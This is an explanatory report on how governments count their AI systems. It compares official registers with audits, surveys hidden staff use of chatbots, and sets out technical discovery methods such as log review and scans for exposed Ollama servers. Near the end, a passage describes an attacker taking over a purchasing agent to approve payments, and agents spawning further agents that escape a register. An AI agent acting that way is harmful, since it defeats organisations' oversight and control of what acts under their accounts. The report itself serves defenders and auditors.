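Some of the Netherlands Court of Audit's other figures also seem to use a narrower count. Its *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) reports that 88 percent of the organisations use no more than three systems, and the heaviest users are the police with 23 and the benefits agency UWV with 10. Within those limits, seventy organisations could have at most about 280 systems in total. The figures probably leave out many of the experiments and abandoned projects. Anyone who quotes the Dutch total should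 say which stages it covers.

DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a legal news summary, reports that Dutch agencies do not have to enter all their AI in the register and that the rules single out systems considered high-risk. According to *Netherlands* (2026), an article on Dutch administrative law, no national act defines an automated administrative decision, and policy documents define the systems involved in various ways. One set of government guidelines describes an algorithm as a formula or model that a computer runs to solve a problem or answer a question, which would cover much ordinary software.

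An auditor could not work out how many of the 433 systems were wrongly absent from the register without knowing how many were high-risk. The organisations often could not have supplied that information. They told the Court that they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. The Court also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. An agency that doesn't assess a system, or rates its risk too low, can leave it out of the register without feeling that it has broken a rule.

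### Canada and California

In Canada, researchers published a register of government AI before the federal government did. Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues launched the Tracking Automated Government register in 2024 with 303 tools, which they had found through news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. At the time, the federal government published only impact assessments for automated decision systems, fewer than 20 of them. It released its first AI register, with about 400 systems, in November 2025.

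The official list is therefore longer than the researchers' list, unlike in the UK and the Netherlands. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the register is complete. The lists date from different years and use different definitions, and a register of 400 systems could still lack many of the researchers' 303. Finding out how many are missing would require matching the entries in the two lists.

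The federal government drew much of its register from existing documents, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information releases, so it did not have to rely on every office remembering its AI in reply to a single request. But a tool that none of those documents mentions would still be missing from the register.

California offers the clearest test of a legal duty to inventory AI. A 2023 state law, Assembly Bill 302, requires the Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use or plan to use. The definition includes systems that only assist a human decision, if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies and stated in its first report, in 2025, that none of them had such a system.

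The news site CalMatters quickly found reasons to doubt the official count of zero. The state's prison system uses software to score how likely inmates are to reoffend. Its unemployment agency had suspended payments on about 600,000 legitimate claims during the pandemic because of a fraud-scoring tool. The journalists did not attempt a full count, and the unemployment tool might no longer have been in use. But the prison software alone makes the official count hard to accept, since the definition explicitly includes criminal justice and covers systems that only assist a decision.

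### What a duty to report changes

| Government | Official list | Separate count | Method of the separate count | Difference in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, March 2024 | 7 records | 74 use cases | Auditors' survey | Register includes non-AI tools but omits most internal uses |
| Netherlands, October 2024 | About 22 of the systems counted | 433 systems | Lists that auditors requested, plus interviews | Auditors included experiments and abandoned systems |
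| Canada, 2024 and 2025 | About 400 systems | 303 tools | Researchers' search of public documents | Different years and definitions |
| California, 2025 | 0 systems | No total | Journalists' examples | Agencies judged their own risk |

Mandatory reporting does seem to lengthen a register. The UK's records multiplied after March 2024, and probably would not have without the mandate. Not all of the growth came from the mandate, though. Of 36 records that the Government Digital Service described as recent in May 2025, ten came from local councils and devolved administrations, outside the central government departments where the mandate began.

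Whether the obligation is a law or a policy appears to matter less. The UK made its progress without a statute. When asked earlier about a legal duty, the government said the standard was still "maturing," according to Parallel Parliament. California had a statute and reported nothing. In the United States, Congress made the federal inventories a legal requirement in 2022, but the IRS inventory still omitted contracted tools in 2025. These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of legislation, but they show that a legal duty does not produce a full list by itself. British officials have to promise a record before they receive money, whereas a Californian agency could answer "none" without any follow-up.

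A weakness of registers limited to high-risk systems is that the agency's own risk rating determines whether outsiders ever hear of a system. An agency that must list every system and state its risk level can still get the level wrong, but readers can see the entry and dispute it. When the US Department of Homeland Security lowered the status of a tool for checking travellers' identities, US readers could object because the tool was still on the list.

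The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, keeps an internal register of AI use cases with a named owner for each. It commits to reporting the high-risk ones to the government's Digital Transformation Agency, according to *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* on APS AI Tracker, a site that uses an AI model to follow changes in agencies' public statements. Outsiders can't check the register, but an auditor could ask for it and question the uses that the commission had rated low-risk. The commission's statement describes only a procedure, so it doesn't establish whether the register is complete.

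The Dutch audit came closest to a full count of the AI in a central government. The auditors started from a fixed list of organisations, asked each one for every AI system at any stage, and interviewed some of them about their answers. They found about 20 times as many systems as those organisations had put in the public register. Among the registers, Canada's has the most promising approach. It draws on several kinds of document, so a system that an office forgets to declare may still appear in an answer to Parliament. A government could combine the two approaches by compiling a draft list from its own documents and asking each organisation to correct it. The combined method would still miss a tool that appears in no document and that nobody in the organisation recognises as AI.

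## How much AI use staff do not report

An auditor can find a forgotten contract by reading the paperwork, but shadow AI often leaves none, and the staff who use it may not want their managers to know. Estimates of the share of workers who keep quiet about using AI range from a tenth to two-thirds, largely because researchers asked about different behaviour.

### Shadow IT before chatbots

Employees used unapproved technology, which researchers call shadow IT, long before they had chatbots. Typical examples were personal file-sharing accounts and databases that a department had built for itself. Studies repeatedly found that people did this because the official system didn't do what they needed, and they could open a free account in minutes instead of waiting months for a new system to be approved.

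Managers often had little idea how much unapproved software their staff used. In 2015 the network-equipment maker Cisco reported that IT departments believed their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while traffic logs showed 730. The figures are old and come from a company that sold a service for finding unapproved software, and a log may count a website that one person opened once. But even if only a fifth of the 730 should be counted, the IT departments' estimate was about a third of the true number.

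The old motives also apply to AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 70 percent of employees who use AI at work use free public tools, while 42 percent use tools from their employer. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, 21 percent of people whose tools were self-funded or possibly unapproved said these outperformed their company's systems, according to EconoTimes' *Deloitte Estimates UK Workers Spend £1 Billion a Year*.

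Unlike a file-sharing account, AI can also make people look lazy or replaceable, which gives them a reason to hide their use of it. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that many workers in the Deloitte survey kept quiet because they worried managers would think AI could do their jobs. The worry about looking lazy has some basis. When the software company Atlassian asked nearly 1,000 US office workers to rate an imaginary colleague, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend her for a prominent project if she had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Yet Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* also reports that about three in four workers are open about their AI use with managers and peers.

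### Asking staff directly

The best-known figure on hidden AI use is that 57 percent of employees conceal it. It comes from Gillespie and colleagues, who surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 32,000 of them employees, between November 2024 and January 2025. The figure combines answers to two questions about how often people had avoided revealing that they used AI tools in their work and how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own. It counts even an answer of "rarely" as concealment.

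On that basis, 61 percent had avoided revealing their AI use and 55 percent had passed off AI content as their own, according to IDM's *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns*, an article by the researchers. Counting "rarely" as a no lowers the figures to 42 and 39 percent. The questions also seem to have covered only employees who use AI at work. Since 27 percent of employees never do, 57 percent of users would be about 42 percent of all employees.

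Neither question covers whether the employer had approved the tool. Someone who drafts an email with the company's Copilot licence and sends it without mentioning that could truthfully answer yes to both. Two other questions come closer to measuring shadow AI. In the study's report, 56 percent had used AI tools without knowing whether they were allowed to (IDM's article gives 66 percent instead), and 44 percent had used AI in ways that broke a policy or guideline.

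Breaches were most common where the employer had banned generative AI, at 67 percent, compared with 33 percent where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, which would support offering staff an approved alternative. But some of the gap exists because staff have fewer rules to break where there is no policy, and probably also because some employers banned the tools in response to misuse.

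The sample is better than those in most surveys of this kind. The researchers recruited about 1,000 adults in each country, matched them to the population by age, gender and region, and removed people who failed attention checks. But the respondents came from online panels, and because the national samples are the same size, Estonia counts for about as much as India in the global result. KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, paid for part of the study, though the university team says it worked independently.

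The Deloitte survey, which covered 25,000 UK workers in May and June 2026, is more useful here because it separates secrecy from rule-breaking. Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers* reports that two-thirds had used generative AI for work, and almost a third had done so without their employer's knowledge. TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour*, apparently about the same survey, gives the second figure as a third of AI users, which would be about a fifth of all workers. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten workers had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. So at most about half of the secret users had used such a tool.

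Surveys by software companies tend to give higher figures. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools, almost seven times Deloitte's figure for similar behaviour. The two-thirds figure apparently comes from a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. In a survey of 1,000 US employees by the payroll company Gusto, 45 percent had used AI without telling their manager, according to Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss*. But only 26 percent said their company had a strict AI policy, so many of the 45 percent may not have been required to tell anyone.

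A company that sells workplace software may benefit from alarming numbers. Its numbers may still be right, but this incentive is a good reason to ignore any percentage published without the exact question and a description of who answered it.

Academic surveys can mislead too. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 chatbot users, or 62 percent, reported using one secretly. Participants' main task was to describe such an experience, so people who had one may have been more willing to take part. The study is more informative about motives, which it sorts into eight groups, than about how common secrecy is.

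Some people claim to have used AI when they did not. In a survey by the website Omni Calculator, 10 percent of workers said they had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves. Among team leads, the figure was 18 percent. Where managers reward AI adoption, a direct survey could therefore overstate some kinds of use and understate others.

Government staff are largely missing from this research. The largest 2026 survey of them comes from InnovateUS, which trains US public employees and collected more than 106,000 responses before its courses. Blake (2026), in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*, reports that some 51 percent had never used generative AI, and that 19 percent of those non-users were unsure whether they were allowed to. These figures cover people about to take a course, who may differ from their colleagues, and do not measure whether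 staff conceal their AI use.

Gillespie and colleagues found that 43 percent of public administration employees used AI at least every few months, the lowest rate among 18 sectors. After accounting for how often people used AI, they found no difference between sectors in inappropriate or complacent use, a broad category that includes hiding AI use. Public employees who use AI may therefore hide it about as often as AI users in other sectors, although the researchers did not draw representative samples of each sector.

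Whether staff are hiding a tool or only their use of it makes a large difference to an inventory. An employee who conceals her use of an approved drafting tool leaves no gap in a US agency's inventory, which has only one entry for drafting. But if she conceals using the same tool to decide who gets a benefit, the inventory is missing a high-impact use. A survey meant to find undeclared deployments should therefore ask, for each use, which tool it involves, what it is for, whether the agency approved it and whether the manager knows.

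### Asking about colleagues

People tend to give answers that make them look good, even in anonymous surveys. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. One way around it is to ask people what their peers do, so they don't have to admit anything about themselves.

In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, compared with about 90 percent for their peers. The students are one another's peers, so the two figures should roughly agree if both measure the same thing. In the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, Kale attributes the gap mainly to shame. The researchers asked a second group of undergraduates to explain the result, and many said admitting to AI use would make a student look incompetent.

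However, this gap could appear even if every student answered honestly. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes the 90 percent as the share of students who believed that the average student uses AI. Imas gives a similar account in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, saying the researchers asked about "a representative friend." If 60 percent of students use AI, the typical student is a user, and all 338 could correctly say so.

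Students may also overestimate their peers' use because they notice the people who have a chatbot open and not the people who don't. The Hechinger Report points out that the same thing happens in surveys about alcohol and drugs. It can also happen at work, where one careless employee in an office of 20 can be seen by the other 19. Gillespie and colleagues found that 63 percent of employees had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, while 47 percent admitted to doing so themselves.

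Questions about peers can still produce accurate answers. *Liar, liar, pants on fire! Social desirability bias in software piracy research* (2022) compared self-reports and peer reports of software piracy with what people did in an experiment. Only the self-reports showed strong social desirability bias. An employer using this method should ask for a number, because answers about a typical colleague can't be turned into a rate. One such question is "How many of the five colleagues you work with most have used an unapproved AI tool this month?"

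### List experiments

A list experiment asks people about themselves but hides each person's answer. Suppose an agency wants to know how many of its 2,000 employees have used unapproved AI. It splits them at random into two groups of 1,000. People in one group see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than five years," and report only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four plus a fifth: "I have used an AI tool for work that the agency has not approved."

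If the first group averages 1.80 true statements and the second averages 2.05, the fifth statement accounts for the difference of 0.25. This means about 25 percent of employees, or 500 people, have used unapproved AI, but nobody can tell which ones. If only 10 percent say yes when the agency asks them directly, that gives an estimate of 200 users. The difference of 300 is an estimate of how many users won't admit it.

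*Hidden Topics* (2026), a paper that adapts list experiments to study AI models, sets out the two assumptions the method depends on. People must report their totals truthfully, and the sensitive statement must not change how they respond to the others. The first assumption is likely to fail for someone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true of them. Researchers therefore try to include one statement that is true of almost everyone and another that is true of almost no one.

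Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. Students reported how many statements on a list applied to them, but not which ones. Those who saw only four harmless statements averaged 1.821, while those who also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT averaged 2.058, which implies that 23.7 percent had cheated. When the researchers asked the first group directly, 9.6 percent said they had.

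In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap among people paid to take part in research studies. They surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform for such studies, and asked whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete one.

| Group and behaviour | Direct question | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|
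| Chicago undergraduates, AI use | about 60% | about 90% (peers) |
| Vietnamese undergraduates, past cheating with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% (list) |
| Vietnamese undergraduates, intention to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% (list) |
| Prolific workers, AI help on a study | 11.3% | 14.2% (list) |

Of the three list results, only the gap for past cheating is clearly larger than chance would explain. This is probably because the Vietnamese students had the most to lose, since their university can expel repeat offenders. The Prolific question didn't mention rules, and some studies allow AI. A list experiment should therefore reveal more unreported use in an agency that disciplines people for using chatbots than in one that only discourages it.

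Protecting respondents' privacy this way makes the estimates less precise. In the Vietnamese study, the share of students who had cheated could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent. Estimates for smaller groups can be impossible. Nguyen and Goto estimate that 33 percent of women in their later years of study had cheated, 43 points more than women in their early years, which implies a rate of minus 10 percent for women in their early years. If an office of 200 people ran the same experiment and its answers varied as much, the margin of error would be about 29 points either way. The method suits a large department, but even there it produces only a percentage, with no names, tools or purposes to add to an inventory.

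### Checking answers against chat logs

To check what people told them, Sehgal and colleagues used a separate study of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. They matched the times of these chats with the workers' records of 712,930 study submissions, then had an AI model judge whether ChatGPT had helped with the answers. By this measure, 68.4 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

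The donors used ChatGPT more than Prolific workers in general, so the 68.4 percent isn't directly comparable with the survey results. But about 63 percent of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If the donors were typical of those weekly users, at least 43 percent of all the surveyed workers had used it on a study, three times the list estimate.

The true figure may be lower, because the donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each and a single mistake by the AI model would be enough to count someone as a user. A researcher who checked 100 submissions by hand agreed with the model on 88.

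If the gap is real, it may be because many workers forgot they had used ChatGPT. It had helped with only 1 percent of the submissions, and a worker who asked it one question two years ago might not remember or might not think of it as help. Shame probably isn't the main cause, because the list experiment had already hidden people's answers, though asking indirectly can't correct for forgetting. A survey that asks about the past week should have less trouble with this than one that asks about "ever."

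Counting the people who use AI can also be misleading. The logs show that most of the donors had used ChatGPT on a study, but 5 percent of them accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. If AI use in a government office follows the same pattern, a survey could find that most staff have used an unapproved chatbot without identifying the few who account for most of the use, whom an inventory office most needs to find.

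### Estimating AI use from text

Researchers can find AI use in writing without asking people about it. They run a large number of documents through software that detects AI-written text, then count how many authors disclosed using AI.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles that 1,500 US newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram classed about 9 percent of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles and found that 96.5 percent of their authors had not disclosed any AI use.

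The reliability of the 9 percent figure depends on the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written articles it wrongly flags. The detector flagged roughly 16,700 articles. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, people wrote about 1,700 of these, and the finding still holds. If the rate is 5 percent, people wrote nearly 9,000, more than half of those flagged. False positives also inflate the rate of non-disclosure, because a reporter who didn't use AI has nothing to disclose.

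Disclosure appears to be even rarer in academic journals. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI use, about one in a thousand. The 75,000 include papers written without AI, so the disclosure rate among papers written with it is higher. But even if only a tenth of the papers were written with AI, that rate would be about 1 percent.

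Journal policies seem to have made little difference to how much researchers use AI for writing. In a wider set of 5,114 journals, 70 percent had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. He and Bu found no significant difference in the growth of AI-assisted writing between journals with a policy and those without one.

People who don't report AI use are not always hiding it. Some publishers don't ask authors to declare AI help with grammar and spelling, though a detector may still pick it up. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) argues that publishers treat disclosure as a simple reporting requirement, even though authors find the statements hard to write and worry about how readers will take them. Government staff may have the same difficulty describing a "use case" on an inventory form.

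An agency such as the UK's Ministry of Defence could run a detector on its own policy papers to estimate roughly how many contain AI-written passages. The detector would miss AI used only to search, score or summarise material for the author's own reading. It also could not show whether a chatbot was approved or banned; the agency would need network or account records for that. A detector can also flag a paper written entirely by a person, so a manager who confronts its author may be making a false accusation.

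## Finding AI on networks, devices and cloud accounts

A survey can estimate how many people use unapproved AI, but an inventory has to list the tools and the offices that use them. Computers record much of this information automatically, in logs of visited websites, lists of installed programs and itemised cloud bills. Using technical records like these to find the hardware, software and services in use is called asset discovery. Security teams were doing it long before chatbots because they can't protect machines they don't know about.

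US federal agencies already have to do some of this. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets security rules for the government's civilian networks. After a hacking campaign against SolarWinds devices showed how little CISA could see of those networks, it ordered agencies to keep better track of what was on them. Since April 2023, agencies have had to run an automated search of at least all their IPv4 addresses (the older kind of internet address) every seven days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Directive Improves Asset Visibility, Vulnerability Detection on Federal Networks*.

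That weekly search finds devices, but it won't find a chatbot that someone opens in a browser, because the chatbot runs on another company's computers. An agency looking for AI therefore needs other sources besides the search it already runs.

### From traces to entries

*Asset management*, guidance published in 2021 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains how organisations can keep track of their technology. It predates ChatGPT, but its procedure needs little change for AI.

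The search team first lists every network, group of devices and cloud account it can examine, and every route staff can take to the internet. It also catalogues signs of AI, such as chatbot web addresses, the names of programs and browser extensions, and the code libraries programmers use to reach a model. To help decide what to look for, the team can use draft guidance published in December 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency, which suggests that organisations using AI in their cyber defence list the models, programming interfaces, access keys and agents involved, with the permissions each one has. NIST has closed the public comment period but not issued a final version. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* now uses the administration's term "super intelligence" in place of AI.

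Next the team collects traces. It can query devices to find out what they are running (active methods) or look for side effects, such as the log entry created when a device contacts a website (passive methods). NCSC recommends using both. Active methods produce more detail, but they may miss new devices and can disrupt fragile industrial equipment. Passive methods give less detail but can reveal things nobody knew to look for. SecurityWeek reports that CISA accepts both from federal agencies, along with log searches and direct queries to cloud systems.

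The raw results are too long to serve as a list of deployments. Three thousand lines in a web log may come from one office using one product, so the team groups them by product and office. NCSC recommends attaching a "last seen" date or a confidence score to each record, which helps separate a tool in daily use from one that somebody tried months ago. Someone then has to ask the office what it uses the product for.

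The team should also test its search. NCSC suggests asking whether someone could connect a new laptop without anybody noticing. For AI, a tester could install an obscure AI extension on a work laptop, start a model on a spare machine and open an account with a chatbot that isn't in the catalogue. If the search misses one of the three, the team knows which source needs work.

### Web traffic

A laptop has to look up a website's numerical address before it can open the site. The organisation's domain name server can log the time and device for each lookup, and the team can compare the names in the log with its catalogue of AI services. This method is inexpensive and covers every device that uses the organisation's server, including personal phones on the office wi-fi. But a lookup doesn't prove that anybody used AI, because a news page with an embedded chatbot can trigger one. The log also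 misses any lookups that a browser sends to an outside server.

The log of a web proxy, a server that relays staff's web traffic, usually also records the user's name, the amount of data sent and whether the proxy allowed the connection. Someone who sends 40 megabytes to a chatbot has probably uploaded files. Unless the organisation decrypts the traffic, the log contains the name of the site but not the page or the text.

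A cloud access broker does a similar job for cloud services, by inspecting outbound traffic or by connecting to the services' administrative controls. NCSC's *Shadow IT* lists brokers among the tools for managing unapproved technology. Some brokers can tell a work account from a personal account on the same site, which may be the only difference between an approved chatbot and shadow AI.

Brokers and similar products recognise AI mainly by comparing connections with a catalogue of known applications. According to Microsoft's documentation, the catalogue for one of its network products includes chatbots, the interfaces through which programs reach AI models, and MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools. Administrators can see who used each service, how often, and how much data they sent. The catalogue may not yet include a newly launched service, and it will probably never include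 an internal tool that uses an AI model.

### What the IRS found in its traffic logs

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, conducted the best-documented search of this kind in government. In June 2023, the Treasury told staff not to send public chatbots queries that might reveal sensitive information. The IRS responded by blocking 39 AI-related websites on its network and switching off AI features in products it already had.

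TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) examined IRS traffic logs for the three months from 31 October 2023. Staff had tried to reach ChatGPT 531 times, and the agency's block had worked. The IRS security team had also identified another AI site that employees should not use, but nobody had written the rule to block it, and the logs showed 191 successful visits.

Staff could also reach the internet through a separate platform that the main block did not cover. The IRS ran this platform for outside training and web conferences and kept it isolated from its own network. The security team found that one employee had used it to reach a generative AI site. The IRS added rules to close both gaps after TIGTA raised them.

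These numbers are small for an agency with tens of thousands of employees, and because they count connections rather than people, a few persistent users could account for most of them. The counts also don't show whether someone drafted a letter, asked about a taxpayer or closed the page at once. Still, the logs showed AI use that the agency had meant to prevent, and an annual request for use cases probably wouldn't have found it.

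TIGTA recommended that the IRS keep checking its logs for AI sites and block more of them. The IRS agreed to issue guidance requiring regular reviews, and an undated page on TIGTA's website lists the recommendation as open. Blocking protects taxpayers' data, but it makes logs less useful for an inventory. A blocked attempt shows that someone wanted the tool, but not whether they then used it on their own phone. The NCSC's David Chismon said in September 2026 that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The IRS's experience supports this, since its security team knew about the unblocked site and still missed it.

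### Accounts, devices, code and bills

Many organisations let staff log in to outside services with their work account. The identity system records who signed in, to which service and when, so a team can search these records for AI companies. The system also lists the permissions that staff have given to outside apps. For example, an AI note-taker that joins video meetings usually needs to read the user's calendar, and when the user clicks "allow," the system records the app, the permission and the date. These permissions are worth checking even if nobody has opened the app for months, because many last until someone withdraws them. The records won't show accounts that staff opened with a personal email address, or the use of chatbots that need no account.

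Device-management software lists the programs and browser extensions on each laptop or phone the organisation manages. It is good for finding desktop chatbots, coding assistants and programs that run a model on the laptop itself. However, an installed program may never have been opened, and a chatbot in a browser tab needs no installation. NCSC warns that management systems may not support older equipment. They also can't list the programs on a personal laptop, though NCSC says a well-deployed system should detect an unfamiliar device when it joins the network.

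A program that uses an outside model needs the provider's web address and an access key, a string of characters that identifies the customer. A team can search the organisation's code repositories for those addresses, for model names and for the libraries that providers publish. Many keys begin with a recognisable prefix, so a scanner can also find keys that programmers have pasted into code by mistake. An abandoned experiment and a system that processes claims every day can look the same in a text search. The team can often tell them apart by checking the provider's account page, which may list when each key was last used and what it cost, though it won't show keys that somebody bought privately.

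Cloud bills usually itemise AI services. They also list rented accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. NCSC recommends comparing cloud bills with asset records to find purchases that nobody registered. A sudden charge for accelerators is worth investigating, but engineers also use these chips for simulations and graphics. Some AI is hard to find from bills because small models can run on ordinary processors, free tools create no charge, and vendors can include AI features in the price of their software without listing them separately.

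### Model servers, inside and outside the firewall

Staff with a reasonably powerful computer can run an AI model without any outside service. Many use Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and lets other software send them prompts through network port 11434. Ollama has no built-in login.

How easily a team can find an Ollama server depends on the installation method. A direct installation accepts requests only from its own computer by default, so a network scan will miss it and the team has to check the list of installed software. The standard installation through Docker, a system for packaging software, accepts requests from other machines. A team can find these servers by scanning port 11434 across the office network, then retrieve the names of their models without sending a prompt.

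If no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can do the same. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the world's IPv4 addresses for Ollama almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They counted an address if it gave the expected Ollama response, then requested only its list of models and its software version. The number of exposed addresses rose 53 percent, from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last.

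Over the year, Xu and colleagues found 152,137 different addresses, more than nine times the number on the last day. About 775 new ones appeared and 761 disappeared each day. Some of this turnover probably comes from servers that changed address, which the count treats as new. The yearly total is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers exist at any one time.

This turnover affects which servers a scheduled scan finds. About 26 percent of the addresses appeared on only one day, the median address appeared on five days, and about 10 percent appeared on at least 90. A weekly scan, which is CISA's schedule, would have about a one in seven chance of catching a server that was online for a single day, but it would catch any server that ran without interruption for a week. Long-running servers are more likely to do regular work for somebody, so a weekly scan should find most of the servers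 that belong in an inventory.

A scan can also miss servers on ports it doesn't check. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 exposed servers by searching every port, and over a quarter of them were not on port 11434. Xu and colleagues scanned only that port in February 2026. If the same share of servers used other ports then, the last day's count should have been more than 21,000. Xu and colleagues also could not detect servers with the newer IPv6 addresses or those behind firewalls or login pages. An organisation can find some of these by scanning its own network from the inside.

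Censys, which maps devices on the internet, later worked on a longer study with SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. That is more than Xu and colleagues found in a full year, perhaps because Censys searches more ports. Both studies describe a few long-lasting servers and many that appeared only briefly. SentinelLABS saw 36 percent of the hosts only once, while the most persistent 13 percent accounted for about three-quarters of all sightings.

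Nearly half of the hosts in that study advertised that their models could call tools, so other software may let those models run code or reach outside systems. An exposed server like this may be part of a working process, not just a private chatbot. Its owner is often hard to identify. Depending on the method, SentinelLABS could not classify even the type of network for 16 to 19 percent of hosts.

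An exposed server also isn't necessarily undeclared. A hobbyist has no duty to declare a model, and a government laboratory may have listed its server but configured the firewall badly. Scans are more useful to an agency that checks its own addresses against the results, because it knows who owns the servers and can look for them in its inventory.

### Which source finds which use

| Source | Public chatbot on a work laptop | AI feature in approved software | Agent using a staff account | Model on the organisation's own machines |
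|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain lookups and proxy logs | Usually | Rarely | If it contacts a known AI service | Only the download |
| Cloud access broker | Usually, often with the type of account | If the catalogue lists the feature separately | If it contacts a known AI service | Rarely |
| Sign-ins and app permissions | If staff use a work login | Rarely | If it asked for its own permissions | No |
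| Software and extension lists | If there is an app or extension | The product, but not the feature | If it runs on a managed device | Usually, on managed devices |
| Code and access keys | No | No | If in-house programmers built it | If in-house code uses it |
| Cloud bills and accelerator use | If the organisation pays | If the vendor charges extra | If the organisation pays | If it uses rented or monitored accelerators |
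| Scan for model servers | No | No | No | If it accepts connections |

The table omits two kinds of use because none of these sources is likely to find them. One is AI that runs on a contractor's computers. For example, the AI that ID.me used to verify taxpayers for the IRS ran as part of ID.me's own service, so the IRS's network would have carried at most the results. An auditor has to look for such uses in contracts or ask the supplier.

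Technical searches can also miss chatbots on personal phones. In *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Doug Ross of the consultancy Capgemini describes a programmer who has no approved tool for a question and looks up the answer on a phone instead. If the phone uses mobile data, the employer's systems record nothing. The employer could still learn about it by asking staff, so a survey is still needed even if a technical search finds nothing.

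### AI that resembles ordinary work

Embedded AI is hard to find in network traffic because it usually shares a connection with the rest of the product. When a clerk clicks "summarise" in her office's online document software, the browser sends a request to the vendor's website, as it does when she saves the document. Encryption hides the contents of both requests. The vendor may then pass the text to a model on another company's computers, but that transfer doesn't cross the office's network.

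NIST acknowledges that embedded AI makes inventories hard to keep current and isn't always easy to identify, especially in other companies' products. The most useful evidence is usually in the product itself. Administrators can check its settings for AI features, and some vendors provide reports of how often staff use each one. Vendors also announce new features in their release notes and may list the outside companies that process their customers' data. An AI developer's name on that list is a strong clue. Somebody has to repeat these checks after each update.

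An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person directing each step. If an employee lets an agent work through her own account, it opens files, sends messages and changes records under her name, and the logs record those actions as hers.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies including CISA and the NCSC, warns of a scenario in which an attacker takes control of a purchasing agent and uses its access to approve payments. Because the agent has a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice. Even without an attacker, an auditor would struggle to tell from such logs that an agent had acted.

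NIST suggests sorting network traffic by whether it comes from an organisation's staff, its ordinary automated processes, its AI tools, or outside. This is sensible for systems the organisation runs itself, but harder when an agent operates an employee's browser. Timing can help. If a user's account opens 400 files in two minutes at three in the morning, a program is almost certainly responsible, though it may be an ordinary backup script. A connection to a model provider or an MCP server at the same time would make an agent much more likely.

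The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity with its own keys, so that its actions appear under its own name. They also recommend keeping a register of approved agents, refusing access to any that aren't on it, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. This should work well for agents that the organisation sets up, but it won't distinguish an employee from an agent that uses her login, because both log in as an approved person with a valid password. Agents can also create further agents to handle parts of a task, so even a complete list of the agents people started may leave some out.

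### Why most alerts can be wrong

A test can be accurate and still produce more false alarms than correct ones if most of what it examines isn't AI. Suppose an agency has 5,000 applications, 100 of which use AI, and a test that catches 90 percent of those 100 but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The test would correctly flag 90 applications and wrongly flag 98.

The test correctly flags 90 applications and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 98 of the other 4,900, or 2 percent. The agency has 188 alerts, and only 48 percent of them are correct. If each alert takes someone half an hour to resolve, the false ones alone take 49 hours.

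The result depends heavily on how common AI is. If 1,000 of the 5,000 applications used AI, the same test would produce 900 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 92 percent of the alerts would be correct. An agency using the same software in both places can therefore expect a smaller share of correct alerts in an office that has hardly any AI than in a data-science unit.

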